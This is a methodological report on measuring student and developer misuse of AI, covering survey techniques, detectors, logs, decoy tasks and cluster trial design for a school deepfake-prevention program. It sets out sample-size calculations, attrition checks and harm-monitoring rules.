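Sehgal and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they asked 2,500 people on Prolific whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study there. When asked directly, 11.3% said yes. A list experiment put the figure at 14.2%, but the difference could be due to chance. The donated histories showed that 68.4% of 408 people had used AI in a study. Those people were all weekly ChatGPT users, compared with about 63% of the people surveyed. If the weekly users in the survey behaved like the donors, at least 43% of all respondents should have said yes. Some may have lied even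 in the list experiment. Others may have forgotten, since the donors had started an average of about 1,750 tasks each and ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of those tasks.

Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that compared list experiments with the truth about each participant, and in both the list was less accurate than a direct question. In the Ugandan tax study, the list raised the rate of false positives, meaning honest firms that appeared to be evaders, from 5% to about 18%. Some participants may misunderstand the task, and others may give a plausible number without counting.

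### Randomized response

Randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, uses chance to hide the meaning of each answer. In one version, each student privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether they have made a fake nude of someone they know. A student who rolls a six says "yes" and a student who rolls a one says "no," whatever the truth is. Students who roll any other number answer truthfully.

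A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal what a student has done, but the researcher can still work out the rate for the whole group. One student in six says "yes" because of the die, and two-thirds of students answer truthfully. If *p* is the true rate, the share who say "yes" is 1/6 + (2/3)*p*. To find *p*, the researcher subtracts the forced answers and divides by the share of students who answered truthfully. If 20% say "yes":

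*p* = (0.20 − 1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 0.05, or 5%

The protection is good but incomplete. Of 1,000 students, 50 would have made a fake nude, and about 42 of those would say "yes," because only a roll of one makes them say "no." Since 200 students say "yes" in all, about one in five students who say "yes" has made an image, compared with one in 20 students overall.

As with list experiments, the estimate is less precise than one from honest answers to a direct question. The standard error measures how much an estimate varies by chance between samples. For the share of 1,000 students who say "yes," it is √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. Dividing by two-thirds, as in the formula for *p*, gives a standard error of about 1.9 points for *p*. If the same students all answered a direct question honestly, it would be 0.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 9% with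 the die and from about 4% to 6% with the honest direct question. The researcher would need about 7,600 students using dice to match the precision of 1,000 honest direct answers.

The die is worth using only if it makes students more honest, and they may not trust it. A student who has never made a fake nude but rolls a six must say he has. About 158 of the 1,000 students are in that position, and if 33 of them answer no instead, the estimated rate drops from 5% to zero.

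*More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) tested such methods on real cheating in an online survey of about 6,500 people, who could win $2 in a dice game. Some predicted a roll in their heads and then said whether they had been right. About one in six would have been right by chance, so the extra wins showed that about 25% had cheated, although nobody could tell who. Others won if they reported rolling a six on an online die, which recorded the actual roll. About 5% of them cheated.

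The researchers then asked everyone whether they had reported honestly. When asked directly, only 10% of cheaters in the prediction game admitted it. A version of randomized response with forced answers, like those of the die, did no better. In another version, the crosswise model, participants say only whether their answers to two questions are the same, such as whether they cheated and whether their mother was born in January or February. Almost 30% of cheaters admitted it this way, but about 11% of honest players were also counted as cheaters. For something as rare as making deepfake nudes, these false positives would greatly inflate the estimate. If 2% of students had made one, the crosswise model would put the rate at about 11%.

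Neither method is therefore a safe replacement for a plain, anonymous question, and Bursztyn and colleagues consider list experiments too noisy for most comparisons between a program group and a control group. They recommend alternatives such as an obfuscated follow-up, in which researchers later send the same people a survey that appears unrelated to the program. Students who don't connect the questions with the lesson have less reason to repeat what it taught them. An ethics committee would have to approve the concealment, and the researchers should explain it to students afterwards.

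### What proctors and students reported about the same test

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, recorded rule-breaking in two ways. In spring 2025, they gave undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI and forbade it to the rest. Everyone then took a five-question test on which outside help was forbidden.

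Two proctors in each computer lab watched the students and marked violations on a seating chart. About a week later, the students answered a questionnaire about whether they had used unauthorized help on the test, such as answers found online or AI.

| Evidence of a violation | AI forbidden while learning | AI allowed while learning |
|---|---|---|
| A proctor flagged the student | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| The student admitted it later | 1.0% | 10.6% |
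| Either | 3.9% | 17.5% |

Violations were 13.6 percentage points more common among students who had been allowed AI earlier (95% confidence interval about 5 to 22 points). The analysis covers 205 students, so the rates correspond to about four violators in the control group and 18 in the AI group. These figures count both lookups and AI use, so they measure cheating on the test rather than AI misuse alone.

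The proctors and the questionnaire identified mostly different students, so either method alone would have missed many of the violations that the other recorded. Of the four violators recorded in the control group, proctors caught three, and only the fourth admitted a violation. In the AI group, the published estimates suggest that only about two of the roughly nine students whom proctors flagged admitted one. Some of the rest presumably lied, though proctors can also misread what they see.

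Each group had its own lab, so the proctors probably knew which group they were watching and may have watched the AI group more closely. That can't explain the gap in students' own admissions, which was even larger. A likelier explanation is that the AI group could get help more easily, because the researchers had opened a ChatGPT account on its computers for the learning phase and students may still have had easy access to it when the test began. A week later, both groups took another test without AI, and neither the proctors nor the students reported any violations.

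Students can underreport AI use even when it is allowed. Chat logs showed that 29% of students in the AI group had ChatGPT draft text for their essays, but only 17% said so on the questionnaire. Because they had broken no rule, embarrassment or forgetting over the week explains the gap better than fear of punishment.

### Software that detects AI writing

Detection software estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text, so researchers can check essays without asking students anything, but its accuracy varies. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. Newer detectors can be much more accurate. Pangram, which Contractor and Reyes used, had error rates close to zero in a 2025 comparison by Brian Jabarian and Imas.

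Even a low rate of false flags matters when few students break the rule. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 45 AI essays and about 10 human ones, so nearly one in five flags would be wrong. An evaluator who knows both error rates can still correct the total, as with the die. The detector flags 5.45% of essays, and (0.0545 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) gives the true rate of 5%. This correction works for a group but can't show which flagged students are innocent, so evaluators should remove names from the essays and not pass individual results to teachers.

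A program could also change the detector's error rates. If a lesson on chatbots teaches students to rewrite AI text in their own style, fewer of their essays will be flagged even if just as many students cheat. The detector can't distinguish AI use the teacher allowed from cheating. It checks only prose, while about half of the AI-assisted submissions in the Prolific study involved answers such as choices, ratings or single words.

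### Access logs

Logs of what people did on a computer can show patterns that a survey would miss. In the donated histories, 5% of people accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. If misuse in schools is similarly concentrated, a program could reach almost every student and still miss the few responsible for most of it.

Logs cover only the service or network that keeps them. More than three-quarters of the donors also used another AI service at least monthly, and the study did not include those histories. A school's network log might show that somebody opened a nudify site, but not whether they made an image, and it would not record a student using mobile data. If a lesson mentions that the school keeps logs, students may switch to mobile data, and the drop in logged visits would look like an improvement.

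Usage records also reveal far more than an evaluator needs. A chat history may include questions about illness, family or sexuality. Sehgal and colleagues obtained consent and ethics approval, but the form for the follow-up study said that the researchers might connect responses "to prior research records" without naming the link to people's ChatGPT histories. A clearer request would be fairer, although people with something to hide might then refuse, which would make misuse look rarer. For a school evaluation, counts of blocked visits to nudify sites would be enough, without any record of who made them.

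### Decoy tasks

A decoy task gives people a chance to break a rule under conditions that researchers control, as in the dice games and the fake websites that tested warnings about sharing sexual images. Decoys measure what people do instead of what they say they do, but only in one artificial situation. Cheating to win $2 differs from handing in a chatbot's essay. The risk of detection also matters, since cheating was five times as common in the dice game where nobody could be caught as in the one that recorded the roll.

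The prediction game can also measure a group's cheating rate without identifying anyone to punish. Before and after a course on academic honesty, a school could have students privately predict a die roll for a small prize, then compare the share who claim to have predicted correctly with the one in six expected by chance.

Decoys require deception, so researchers should explain the purpose afterwards. Höglinger and Jann did this at the end of their survey and assured participants that they would receive their bonuses whatever they had answered. For deepfakes, explaining afterwards would not be enough, because a fake nudify app for students would invite children to try to sexualize a classmate and might teach some of them that such apps exist.

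## Designing a trial that can show benefit or harm

Honest answers about misuse are of little use if the study can't separate a program's effect from everything else that changed that school year. The 2015 standards of the Society for Prevention Research remain the fullest guide to doing this. Gottfredson and colleagues deliberately made them stricter than the field's usual practice and warn against treating them as a checklist for any single study. A school trying out its first deepfake lesson could not meet them all, but several studies of the same program together could.

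### Turning the standards into steps

The evaluator first describes the program in enough detail for others to repeat it, including what happens in each lesson, who teaches it and how much training the teachers get. A description like "a talk on responsible AI" is too vague. The evaluator also identifies the core components, the parts expected to produce the effect. In a deepfake course, these might be practicing what to say when someone sends a fake image and discussing in class what students think of people who share fakes.

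The evaluator also writes down the program's theory of how the lesson changes behavior and measures the steps in between. For example, the discussion might convince students that their classmates despise forwarding images, and that belief might stop some of them from doing it. If the belief did not change, the lesson needs work. If it changed and students still forwarded images, the theory was probably wrong.

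The next step is to assign schools at random and report exactly how. In the British trial of the anti-bullying program KiVa, a statistician from outside the study assigned the schools. The assignment also balanced the two groups on school size and the share of pupils eligible for free meals (Clarkson, Bowes and colleagues, 2022, *The UK stand together trial*).

The evaluator then records what students in both groups received. Clarkson and colleagues counted a school as following the program if every class received at least 70% of the lessons due, and planned to observe lessons in 16 schools. They also asked the comparison schools what they were doing about bullying. In Illinois, for example, a trial would compare a new program with the lessons that schools already have to teach.

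Evaluators need the same records to calculate the cost accurately. They should count teachers' time, training and rooms as well as the price of the materials. *The effects and costs of an anti-bullying program (KiVa)* (Bowes, Babu and colleagues, 2024) put the full first-year cost at £38.18 per pupil, then subtracted £17.40 because KiVa schools estimated that about 40% of the material overlapped with lessons they had to teach anyway.

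Someone other than the teachers should collect at least some of the data, and follow-up should continue for at least six months after the program ends. But if a program teaches 11-year-olds in the hope of preventing something they might do at 14, the evaluator has to wait until they are 14.

### How many schools a trial needs

Suppose 2% of students would make a fake nude without the program and 1% would with it. The evaluator wants 80% power, which means that 80 out of 100 such trials would detect a real difference of this size. The evaluator also uses a 5% significance level, so that if the program did nothing, only about 5 trials in 100 would wrongly report a difference. If chance assigned students one by one, each group would need:

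*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99] ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300 students

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The expression in square brackets is the chance variation in the two groups, and the last term is the square of the difference the trial is designed to detect. Because of that square, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of students needed.

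Programs go to whole schools, and students at the same school tend to resemble each other, so each additional student from a school adds less information. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of an outcome's total variation that lies between schools rather than within them. Parker, Nunns and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials*, calculated 529 of these correlations from five British trials. Most of those based on students' own answers were below 0.04.

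The design effect is the number by which the evaluator must multiply the sample to allow for this resemblance. With 100 students per school and a correlation of 0.02, it is:

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02 = 2.98

The trial therefore needs about 6,900 students in 69 schools per group, or 138 schools in all. Surveying more students in each school helps only a little. With 200 per school, the trial would still need about 58 schools per group, and it would need at least 46 however many students were surveyed in each.

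*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, a Chinese trial in 24 classes, had six classes in each of its four groups. Xiong enrolled every available class and did not calculate the necessary size in advance. That may be enough to study a skill that everyone uses, but it is far too small for a rare act. If half of the trial's 480 students had taken a course on deepfakes instead, about 5 of the 240 untrained students would have made a deepfake image. Even if no trained student had made one, a difference that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, before allowing for similarities between classmates.

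A program that halves misuse would also be unusually effective, since anti-bullying programs reduce bullying by less than a fifth on average. The table shows how many 100-student schools each trial group would need to detect a reduction of one-half or one-fifth in three outcomes. The 10% rate for forwarding is invented, and teenagers reported the other two rates to Thorn in late 2025.

| Outcome | Rate without the program | Schools per group to detect a halving | Schools per group to detect a fall of one-fifth |
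|---|---|---|---|
| Made a fake nude of someone | 2% | 69 | 517 |
| Was the target of one | 4% | 34 | 254 |
| Forwarded one | 10% | 13 | 96 |

These figures may be too optimistic. Thorn's rates cover anything that has ever happened to a teenager, but a trial counts only what happens after the lessons. Targets also cluster more than makers do, because one boy can make images of 30 girls at the same school, which raises the intraclass correlation.

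The starting rate is uncertain. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) surveyed 557 American teenagers in January 2025, and 36% said that someone had made a sexual AI image of them without their consent. If that were the true rate, about three schools per group would be enough in theory to detect a halving. Thorn found 6% in an earlier survey that asked a different question. Only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw Steel's consent form agreed to let their child take part, so the families may have been unusual. An evaluator should therefore pilot the trial's exact questions on a small sample before deciding how many schools to recruit.

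### Getting an answer with fewer schools

Few sponsors of an AI course could recruit 138 schools, but several districts could run smaller trials of the same course with the same questions and pool the data. The English study described in *Focused deterrence* pools seven trials in five places, with about 2,000 people in total. The program it tests combines warnings to people at risk of violent offending with offers of support. Gottfredson and colleagues say that if pooling is meant to rule out a fluke, every site has to deliver the same program. Trials of different versions can show whether an idea works more broadly, but a failure in one of them could be caused by changes to the program.

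The evaluator could also measure a more common act that is closer to the harm than a quiz score is, such as forwarding. A program could reduce forwarding without changing the number of images made, so the evaluator should report the two separately.

A staggered rollout helps when a district insists that every school get the program. Researchers randomly assign schools to start this year or next year, and the late starters serve as the control group until they begin. A one-year delay therefore can't show whether an effect lasts three years.

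When a whole state makes a change at once, researchers can use a comparison time series, which measures the same outcome many times before and after the change, both in that state and in a similar place that did not make it. Gottfredson and colleagues give the example of a study of Michigan's child car seat law, which compared injuries among children under 4 over the four years before the law and nearly two years after it. A comparison state makes such a study much stronger, because other things may have changed at the same time as the law. To study Illinois this way, evaluators would now have to rely on questions that surveys there and in a neighboring state happened to ask before the schools' deadline.

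If a state gives extra help only to schools with more than a certain number of reported cases, researchers can compare schools just above and just below the cutoff. This is called a regression discontinuity design, and Gottfredson and colleagues rank it second only to random assignment. They are much less confident about picking similar-looking schools afterwards and adjusting for the differences.

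### Students who drop out

Losing participants (attrition) can ruin a trial that began well. In *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum*, Hansen, Beamon and colleagues (2023) set out to follow fifth-graders who took police-taught drug lessons. The first survey was answered by 6,122 students, but 2,049 gave usable answers just after the lessons and 1,486, or 24% of the original group, did a year after the first survey. Most of the loss came from schools that closed or dropped out during the pandemic, and some came from duplicate ID numbers and mismatched birth dates.

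The study had no real control group either. For each student, the researchers used data from 25 older studies to calculate how a similar child would probably have developed. A year later, 1.8% of the students had drunk alcohol in the past month, compared with 9.7% of these "virtual controls." Hansen and colleagues conclude that the program worked. But the virtual controls were already drinking more before the lessons began (2.4% against 1.7%), and the older data could not reflect a pandemic that kept many ten-year-olds at home. The students who stayed in the study had also given slightly more conventional answers at the start than the full sample.

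With the same losses, a deepfake trial that started with 6,900 students per group would end with about 1,700. The missing students could also differ from those who remain. A school that expels students for making fake nudes removes them from its own follow-up survey, so a program that encouraged expulsion would seem to reduce misuse even if those students kept making them elsewhere.

One way to check how much missing data could matter is to assume the most extreme outcomes for the missing participants. Clarkson and colleagues planned to recalculate the KiVa result as if every lost pupil in the program group had been bullied and none in the control group had, and then the reverse. This is informative when few are missing, as when Bowes and colleagues kept 90% of pupils in both groups. With only 24% remaining, the check would be useless, because a 2% rate among those who answered could mean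 anything from 0.5% to 76% of the original group.

Attrition biases a comparison most when it differs between groups. In Xiong's trial, 114 of the 120 students who practiced the decision routine with AI took one of the later tests, compared with 103 of the 120 who had only the AI. If the weaker students left, the AI-only group would look better than it was.

### Spillover and changing tools

For deepfakes, which travel through group chats, assigning whole schools is safer than assigning classes. Assigning classes would require fewer students if the training affected only the classes that received it. With 20 students per class and the same correlation of 0.02, the design effect falls to 1.38, and a trial could detect the drop from 2% to 1% with about 3,200 students per group instead of 6,900. But students talk to friends in other classes, and a student who decides not to forward an image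 protects people in both trained and untrained classes. If the untrained classes got half the benefit, their rate would fall to 1.5%, only half a percentage point above the rate in trained classes. The trial would then need about 10,700 students per group, and it would underestimate the effect of a program that worked. Even when assigning whole schools, the evaluator should avoid putting two schools that share a bus route or sports club into opposite groups.

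AI tools can also change during a trial. To deal with this, Xiong gave every class with AI access the same model with web search turned off, and tested students on saved answers. Researchers can't control the market for nudify apps like this. Random assignment still keeps the comparison fair, because app store removals affect both groups, but removals may leave the trial too small. If they cut the rate in the untrained group from 2% to 1%, detecting a halving would take about 139 schools per group instead of 69.

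The lessons can go out of date too. One solution is to keep the core components fixed and let teachers replace the examples under a written rule, with a record of each change. The evaluator should also note the dates of new laws, app removals and well-publicized local cases. These dates help explain why a program worked one year but not the next.

### Who runs the evaluation

People who created or sell a program have reasons to want it to succeed. Gottfredson and colleagues cite a review of psychology in which 92% of findings held up when the original team repeated the work, but only 65% when others did. In criminology, trials by a program's developers found effects more than twice as large as independent trials did. Bias may explain the difference, or developers may deliver their own program better, in which case the larger effect is real but ordinary schools won't get it.

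A cybersecurity firm that offers an AI course can train the teachers and answer their questions, but it should not collect or analyze the trial data or decide whether to publish. The contract should set these limits before the trial starts. A public plan, registered in advance, should name the main outcome so that nobody can choose the most favorable one later. Hiring outside evaluators does not guarantee a sound design. D.A.R.E. America paid for the independent evaluation of its elementary lessons that used virtual controls.

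Having another team repeat the trial also guards against chance results. If there is only one trial, Gottfredson and colleagues suggest a stricter significance level of about 0.5% instead of 5%, which would raise the number of schools needed per group from 69 to about 117.

### Looking for harm and deciding when to stop

Under the standards, a program that does serious harm cannot be called efficacious, but measuring harm is desirable rather than required. A study that never measures harm can therefore seem to pass. Trials of school programs should measure it, because #Tamojunto, a Brazilian course, led more students to start drinking.

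Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions*, report that only 15% of the trial plans in one review listed the harms to expect. Another 10% recorded no harms, on the assumption that a behavioral program was safe. Papaioannou and colleagues recommend identifying how the program might cause harm, searching for similar cases, and asking the people affected. For a deepfake course, the list might include students learning that the apps exist, students deciding that everyone uses them, and victims feeling exposed during a class discussion. Evaluators then ask about each of these in both groups and add an open question for unexpected harms. The KiVa researchers anticipated no risks, but pupils in their program schools came to feel less able to defend victims.

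An independent committee should review the results during the trial and follow rules set in advance. In the trial described in *Focused deterrence*, researchers check after about six months for harm, defined as a reoffending rate at least 10 percentage points higher in the program group. If the average effect is unfavorable at all, they pause enrollment for a month to discuss what to do. In *An intervention to reduce stigma and improve management of depression*, a trial on adolescent mental health, the committee would treat a rise in suicide risk as strong evidence of harm if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 0.27% of the time.

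Neither rule suits deepfakes without changes. A 10-point rise would take the share of students making them from 2% to 12%, which is far too late to act. A rule as strict as the mental-health one could also miss a real increase, because so few students make these images. The committee can use a looser threshold for pausing the trial than for ending it, since a pause does little harm if the alarm is false.

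Timing is the other difficulty, because a stopping rule protects students only if some schools have not started the course when the first survey results arrive. If every school teaches it in October and the first survey is in February, the results will come after the course has ended.

### A plan for a school deepfake program

This plan tests a five-lesson course for ninth-graders, who are about 14 or 15. Unlike many eighth-graders, they will usually still be at the same school a year later.

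| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | The course reduces the share of ninth-graders in American public high schools who make, request or forward a sexual fake of a real person |
| Pilot | Ten schools try the lessons and the survey. The trial goes ahead if at least 90% of the invited schools join and 80% of students answer |
| Size | 160 schools with about 100 students answering in each; chance assigns half to the course |
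| Timing | 80 schools in the first year, 40 with the course and 40 without; the other 80 a year later |
| Comparison | Schools teach their usual lessons and record them. They get the course after the last survey if it proves helpful and safe |
| Main outcome | Whether students did any of the three acts in the past three months, by anonymous survey a year after the lessons |
| Other outcomes | Making an image, counted separately; being a target; whether targets told an adult; beliefs about classmates |
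| Delivery | Every class teaches at least 70% of the course; observers visit 16 schools |
| Independence | A university team assigns schools, runs the survey and publishes the result whatever it is |
| Harm check | A survey three months after the lessons in the first 80 schools, reviewed by an outside committee |
| Cost | Training, materials and staff time, minus the lessons the course replaces |

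If 5% of students in the comparison schools do one of the three acts, this trial has an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 3.5%. It is also large enough to detect a fall in making alone from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller drop. If the pilot shows that these rates are wrong, the team should change the number of schools before the main trial begins.

The committee would postpone the second year's courses if the rate of the three acts were at least 1.5 percentage points higher in the first 40 program schools than in the 40 comparison schools. A harmless program would trigger a postponement by chance about 4% of the time. If the course raised the rate from 5% to 7%, the committee would postpone the second year's courses about 70% of the time. The committee would also hear immediately about any serious event that a school links to a lesson, such as a student using an app the class had discussed.

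Students would not need to give names or codes. Because the trial randomly assigns whole schools, the team can survey all the ninth-graders who took part and compare the schools' rates without matching each student's answers over time. This protects students and avoids the mismatched codes that caused other studies to lose so many participants, although it can't show which students changed. Students who have left the school need a separate invitation.

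The way a trial obtains consent affects the result as much as the questions do. In the KiVa trial, where parents could opt their child out, 93% of eligible pupils answered the first survey. Steel needed parents to opt in, and about one in ten did. An ethics committee may reasonably require opt-in consent for questions about sexual images, and the team would then have to recruit more schools and interpret the result more cautiously. Thorn warned respondents about the subject beforehand and put a link to support on every screen, and both safeguards are worth copying.

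The survey should ask targets what they did rather than what they would do. In Thorn's *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth*, 62% of young people said they would tell a parent if they were targeted, but only 34% of victims had told one.

### A shorter plan for developer training

A company can test its training with far fewer people, because skipping a safety test is more common than making a fake nude and the release log records it. Suppose 60 teams each release ten updates in six months, and 30% of releases go out without a required test. The company randomly assigns 30 teams to get the training now and the other 30 to get it six months later. Releases by one team will resemble each other more than students at one school do, because the same manager makes the decisions. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the trial could detect a fall from 30% to about 14%. Detecting a smaller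 effect would require more teams or a longer wait before the second group is trained.

Teams that share a manager or a release reviewer should be in the same group, or the training will reach teams in the comparison group. Someone outside the training department should take the figures from the log and check a sample of the tests, since teams can learn to record tests they did not run properly. The evaluator should count the concerns staff raise and ask them in an anonymous survey whether they kept any to themselves. If trained teams complete more tests but report fewer problems, the training may have taught them to protect themselves. Managers should see only the totals, because staff who expect the results to affect their next review have a reason to make the log look good.
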